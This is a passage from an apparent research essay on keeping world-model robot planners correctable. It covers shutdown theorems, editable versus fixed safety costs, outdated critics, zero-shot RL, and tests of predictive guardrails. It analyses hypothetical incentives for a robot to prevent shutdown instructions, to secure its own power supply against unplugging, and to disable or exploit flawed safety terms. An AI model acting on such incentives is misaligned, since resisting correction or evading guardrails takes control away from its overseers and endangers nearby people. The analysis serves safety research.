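Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy always waits for approval, tells the truth and leaves the switch working. The crate robot would therefore have to ask before storing each crate. An agent that meets these conditions can still do harm if the human approves a bad action. Nayebi's guarantee of a net benefit assumes that the human always stops actions that look harmful.

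A second theorem covers longer runs and terms that the agent has learned imperfectly, but its conditions rule out agents that look far ahead. It requires each safety margin to exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times a total that includes all the weights, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The margin for the fourth term is smaller than that term's weight, and the total is more than four times that weight. So $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ must be less than 1, which means $\gamma$ must be below 1/9. The bound on the chance of failure also grows rapidly with the number of rounds. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, one of its factors is 111 for three rounds and more than a billion for ten.

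Benavoli and colleagues avoid finite weights by giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority. The robot compares plans by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no task reward can outweigh an instruction once a human has given it. But obeying an instruction could rank equally with never receiving one, and the robot would then have a reason to prevent the instruction for the sake of its task. A planner would also need something like Nayebi's second term, which protects the switch.

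### What each design needs from the planner

Some of these designs need little more than new cost terms, while others change how the planner predicts or searches.

| Design | Could operators load it as a cost? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain goal, with edits as evidence | No | A search whose later actions depend on what people say, and a model of how their words relate to their goals |
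| Counterfactual reward function | Partly | A separate forecast of the cost people would have sent under the harmless policy |
| Unambiguous improvement | Partly | Several costs, and a forecast of what happens if the system does nothing |
| Hudson's transformation | Partly | An option to refuse edits, and a critic that estimates each new cost with edits refused |
| Nayebi's ranked terms | Yes, as a weighted sum | Reliable measures of approval, switch access, truth and impact |
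| Absolute priority for shutdown | Not as an ordinary sum | A planner that compares the shutdown term before the task |

Operators can't represent an uncertain goal just by loading the average of the possible costs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent which can't learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average were its true reward. In the crate example, the average gives 0.6 points for a red crate and 0.4 for a blue one. An open-loop planner with this cost expects 6 points from storing ten red crates. If it asks about the colour first, it expects 5.4, because asking uses up a step and its list of actions can't change in response to the answer. It would therefore not ask.

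## Which cost terms should stay fixed, and does an edit reach the whole system?

LeCun's proposals make only part of the objective swappable, so operators can give the agent a new task but can't rewrite its drives or safety rules. In his 2022 paper, the intrinsic cost, which holds the agent's basic drives, can't be modified from outside. According to Meta AI's summary, this fixed part should also register violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. In his 2024 slides, he calls the guardrails immutable too, and applies them at every level of a hierarchy of planners.

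But in the 2019 debate, LeCun argued that objectives must be updatable because designers can't predict every consequence of the objectives they write. That argument applies to safety rules as much as to task objectives.

### Fixed and editable terms

Suppose the crate robot has a guardrail against coming within two metres of a person. A shelf falls on a worker, and the robot is the only machine nearby that could lift it. If the guardrail is fixed, the operators can't suspend it. If it is editable, they can suspend it in seconds, but so can an intruder who reaches the input terminal, or the robot itself if its plans can include using the keyboard. Holtman's container was fixed, so operators could not have repaired its faulty balancing term through the terminal.

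Fixing a term also achieves little if its weight can change. In LeCun's formula, the configurator multiplies each intrinsic term by a weight, and a weight of zero switches the term off. For example, the robot can cross a crowded corridor at a task cost of 20 or go around it at 32. If the guardrail adds a penalty of *u* for entering the crowd, the robot goes around only when *u* is above 12. The configurator is part of the agent, so a badly trained one could lower *u* and disable a safety term that no human is allowed to edit.

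Even if the weight is also fixed, the scale of the task cost can still change. If operators load a new task cost that doubles every value, the two routes cost 40 and 64, and *u* has to be above 24. A guardrail fixed at 15 would keep the robot out of the crowd under the first task cost but not under the second. A hard constraint avoids the problems with both weight and scale.

### Does anyone know what to fix?

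A fixed term has to be right from the start. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would keep a capable agent controllable or kind. LeCun's paper describes its suggested drives in only a few phrases, and Byrnes, who works full time on this question, thinks several of them would make matters worse.

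Hunger is one of them. If the cost rises as the battery runs down, and the agent predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. A curiosity term gives it a similar reason to secure a supply of new experiences. Byrnes doubts that removing these terms would be enough. An agent may need curiosity to work at all, and useful aims such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives.

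LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. The paper doesn't explain how to compute them, so Byrnes proposes a plausible method. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is feeling joy. A network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. That network might give top scores to a room full of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the robot, or abnormally high scores to an oddly textured video that the agent made itself. Because the planner searches for whatever scores best, it tends to find such errors, both in the frozen network and in the critic that predicts the network's future scores.

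One commenter replied that the intrinsic cost would take the world model's internal summaries as input, not raw video. Byrnes answered that this might ease the first of these problems but would make the labelling harder, because people would have to rate summaries they can't interpret.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Leventov, 2023) proposes an extra module called the Altruism Controller. It would track how much social terms and terms such as power and resources each contribute to a plan, and trigger another round of planning if the balance was unusual. Leventov concedes that this module could fail, and that a robot able to tamper with itself could also tamper with the "immutable" cost. Leventov also suggests training parts of the critic to judge whether plans follow human disciplines such as ethics, physics and game theory. Byrnes replied that it would be unclear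 what code to write for this, even if only one person's opinion of those disciplines counted.

Byrnes's argument shows that a safe intrinsic cost is missing, but not that one is impossible. Byrnes guesses that the human equivalent would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps the low thousands. The argument also concerns agents that can invent plans across a very wide range of possibilities, which the photograph-guided planners of 2025 and 2026 cannot do.

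The hunger example is still a problem for swappable costs in particular, because a fixed drive stays in place when other costs are swapped. Operators who want the crate robot to stand still can send it a stop cost. But if it also has a fixed hunger term, it still has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging its charger. The configurator could set the weight on hunger to zero, but only if it could also do that to a safety term.

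In a comment under Byrnes's post, Leventov suggests treating immutability as a matter of degree. Engineers would leave the intrinsic cost alone while the system runs and revise it slowly, between versions. People would have time to check each change, but they might have to take the old version out of service. Even a planner that ignores edits can predict a shutdown, so it may have a reason to avoid going to the engineers who would correct its guardrail.

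### When the critic still measures the old goal

Editing the cost module doesn't retrain the rest of the system. Suppose operators give a robot a new goal, and the robot plans five steps ahead. Over those steps, the new cost is 5 for heading toward the new goal and 20 for heading toward the old one. But the critic, which estimates the cost of everything after the fifth step, was trained on the old cost, and it adds 60 to the plan for the new goal and 10 to the plan for the old one. The totals are 65 and 30, so the robot still heads toward the old goal.

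| Plan | Next five steps | Outdated critic | Total | Total if a retrained critic adds 10 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the new goal | 5 | 60 | 65 | 15 |
| Head for the old goal | 20 | 10 | 30 | 80 |

The robot keeps pursuing the old goal, although the edit arrived and the cost module works as intended. The planner has no reason to prevent an edit here, though an observer could easily mistake the robot's behavior for resistance. Operators can check for an outdated critic by switching it off. With the critic off, the totals are 5 and 20, and the robot changes course. Reducing the critic's weight *v* below 0.3 has the same effect, since 5 + 60*v* is then less than 20 + 10*v*. Looking further ahead may also help, but slowly. If every extra step widened the gap between the plans by 3 points while the critic's estimates stayed the same, the planner would have to look 17 steps ahead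 to change course.

Most planners that work from a goal photograph don't have this problem. As *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) notes, planning towards a goal with a pretrained world model involves no learned reward or value function. Systems in the TD-MPC family do have such a function. In the version that *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes, a critic trained on recorded rewards scores the end of each plan, and a trained policy proposes actions.

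Because LeCun's critic learns from stored states, engineers could rescore those states with a new cost and retrain the critic. But those states would still come from the robot's behavior under the old goal, so the retrained critic could overestimate the cost of states from which the robot would now act differently.

Older experiments show that learned components can adapt poorly when the reward changes. In a typical test, researchers lower the reward in one region, train the agent only near that region, and check whether it chooses differently when it starts elsewhere. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) found that MuZero, which plans with a learned model, fell well short of ideal adaptation even on a simple task. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed to adapt effectively whether or not the researchers cleared the old training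 records. Old records kept the predicted reward too high, while training on a small set of new ones made the networks forget places the agent had not visited recently.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes a remedy in which old records are discarded only around the places that new ones cover. One of its experiments allowed 3.5 million training steps after the change, whereas moving a slider in MuJoCo MPC changes the robot's behaviour within milliseconds. The comparison is not entirely fair, because these agents had to discover the new reward from experience rather than being given it. The experiments are therefore evidence about critics and other learned components, not about a cost that operators write themselves.

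### Other remnants of the old goal

A trained policy can also keep steering a system toward an old goal after the cost is edited. LeCun suggests using a policy to supply the first draft of each plan, which saves search time. The policy learns by imitating earlier plans, which served earlier goals. If only one draft in 1,000 aims at the new goal, a search that draws 800 drafts has a 55% chance of including at least one that does. In the other 45% of cases, the search has no such plan to choose. In LeCun's Mode-1, the policy acts without planning or using the cost, so editing the cost doesn't change behaviour in that mode until someone retrains or reconfigures the policy.

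Changes to the world model's internal summaries cause a different problem. Suppose a guardrail penalises states in which the 17th number of the summary is high, because that number indicates a nearby person. If the encoder keeps learning, the same number may later indicate something else, and the guardrail would stop protecting people even though its code hadn't changed. Byrnes raises this problem about LeCun's design, in which the intrinsic cost is fixed but the summaries it reads may keep changing. Leventov's answer is to slow the world model's learning so much that the model is practically fixed within each version, but this would lose much of the benefit of learning during a run.

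The summary may also lack the information that a new cost depends on. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that models trained to predict only what matters for a task may omit facts that matter for safety. If the encoder never learned to distinguish a full fuel can from an empty one, adding a penalty alone won't make the robot careful with full cans.

The world model's predictions can also favour an old goal. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* recommends biasing a world model that learns during a run towards optimistic predictions, which make the goal look easier to reach. After the goal changes, the model could remain too optimistic about the old one until new observations correct it.

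Other remnants of the old cost are outside the software. The crate robot may have ordered 200 red crates or started a conveyor before the edit. The new cost governs only what the robot does next, so the robot will cancel the order only if cancelling lowers the new cost.

### Recomputing long-run values for a new cost

A critic can serve many costs if it predicts what will happen instead of what it will cost. Successor features work this way. Engineers, or a learning algorithm, describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$, such as the distance from a goal and the energy used. A network then learns the discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s_0$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards:

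$$\psi^\pi(s_0,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,s_0,a,\pi\Big].$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$, its long-run value is $w^\top\psi^\pi(s_0,a)$. Operators who change the weights $w$ can compute the new long-run values with a single multiplication.

In the earlier example, the two features could be distance from the old goal and distance from the new one. After the fifth step, the plan for the new goal totals 60 on the first feature and 10 on the second, while the plan for the old goal totals 10 and 60. Putting all the weight on the first feature reproduces the outdated critic. Moving the weight to the second gives the new-goal plan a total of 10 and the old-goal plan a total of 60, so the robot heads for the new goal without any retraining.

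However, $\psi^\pi$ still assumes that the robot follows the policy $\pi$. If that policy would take the robot back to the old goal after the fifth step, its distances from the new goal might add up to 50 instead of 10. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes generalized policy improvement, which evaluates the new weights under several learned policies and chooses the action that looks best under any of them.

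Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, learn the features and a whole family of policies together. They start from the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying the visits to each state by its reward and adding up the results gives the long-run value. The method approximates the visits by the product of two learned vectors, a forward one, $F$, and a backward one, $B$. Since only $B$ depends on the state visited, the system can combine it with the reward in advance. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the result as

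$$z_r=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[B(s)\,r(s)\big],\qquad Q_r(s,a)=F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r,$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of training states. To load a new cost $c$, operators set $r=-c$ and compute the task vector $z_r$ once. The agent then takes the action with the highest $Q_r$. The edit therefore updates the long-run values and the policy at the same time.

The training rule also affects whether the agent would resist edits. In the version in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), each value depends on the next action and the next value, and both use the present task vector, as if the present task will stay in force forever. A planner with such a critic would ignore edits beyond its horizon, as counterfactual planning requires, but it could still learn to avoid a power cut.

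*BFM-Zero* (2025) applies the method to humanoid robots. The system trains in a simulator without task rewards, using unlabelled recordings of human movement to guide its behaviour. Users can then give it a reward function or a motion to follow, and it responds without retraining.

These methods are less dependable when the new cost contains an unfamiliar prohibition. Because $z_r$ has a limited number of entries, two different costs can produce the same vector. The system also has to compute the average from a sample of states. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the standard setting specifies a new task with a set of reward-labelled states, typically no more than 10,000. If a hazard appears in one stored state in 20,000, a random sample of 10,000 misses it about 61% of the time. When the sample misses it, a new penalty on that hazard has no effect.

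*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that learning from a fixed set of records can produce errors for actions the records don't cover. The system trains on sample task vectors rather than the operators' reward, so its performance on a new cost depends partly on which tasks it practised. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists consistently near-optimal performance as an open challenge.

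### Can guardrails rely on predicted outcomes?

Even a well-written guardrail that survives every edit protects people only if the world model predicts the harm. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions with language-model agents in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In the strictest setting, a model predicted the consequences of each action that needed checking. If the predicted risk was too high, a gate blocked the action and the agent had to propose another. The tests covered digital office work, scored from 0 to 100 for safety and for task completion, and simulated household tasks. Each cell in the table gives the result without predictions, then with the gate.

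| Model | Digital work: safety | Digital work: completion | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made all four models safer at digital work, but three of them completed fewer household tasks safely. It also made the models process about 6.3 times as much text for digital work and 3.2 times as much for household tasks. When the models could decide whether to consult the predictions, two of the four became less safe at digital work.

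The predictions were part of the problem. Several models detected a much smaller share of the risky actions beyond the first step, although their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy can stay high despite such failures when most actions are harmless. For example, if 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and a predictor flags only 10 of those, with no false alarms, it is 96% accurate but misses 80% of the risky actions.

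When Zhao and colleagues reversed every risk judgement in the predictions, Qwen's safety score for digital work rose to 90.1 but its completion score fell to 13.7, so a high safety score can accompany very little useful work. In another test, they tried each action in a separate copy of the environment and used the observed result in place of the prediction. Qwen scored 84.7 for safety, about the same as with ordinary predictions, which suggests that knowing exactly what one action does is not enough to prevent a violation several actions later.

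A planner with an explicit cost would avoid one weakness of these agents. A language model can be given a warning and still act against it, while the planner automatically adds the predicted penalty to the plan's score. But the planner searches for the lowest predicted cost, and *Towards Safe World Models* points out that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner considers 800 plans, half of them unsafe, and its guardrail catches 99% of the unsafe ones. If the errors are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one unsafe plan gets through, and the planner will choose it if it has a lower predicted cost than the safe ones.

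A new task cost changes which plans have a low cost, and therefore which of the guardrail's errors the search is likely to exploit. A guardrail that worked while the robot stored red crates might fail when the robot stores blue ones, for instance if the blue crates are next to a walkway it has never used. Operators can load the new cost instantly, but they would have to retest the guardrail before relying on it.
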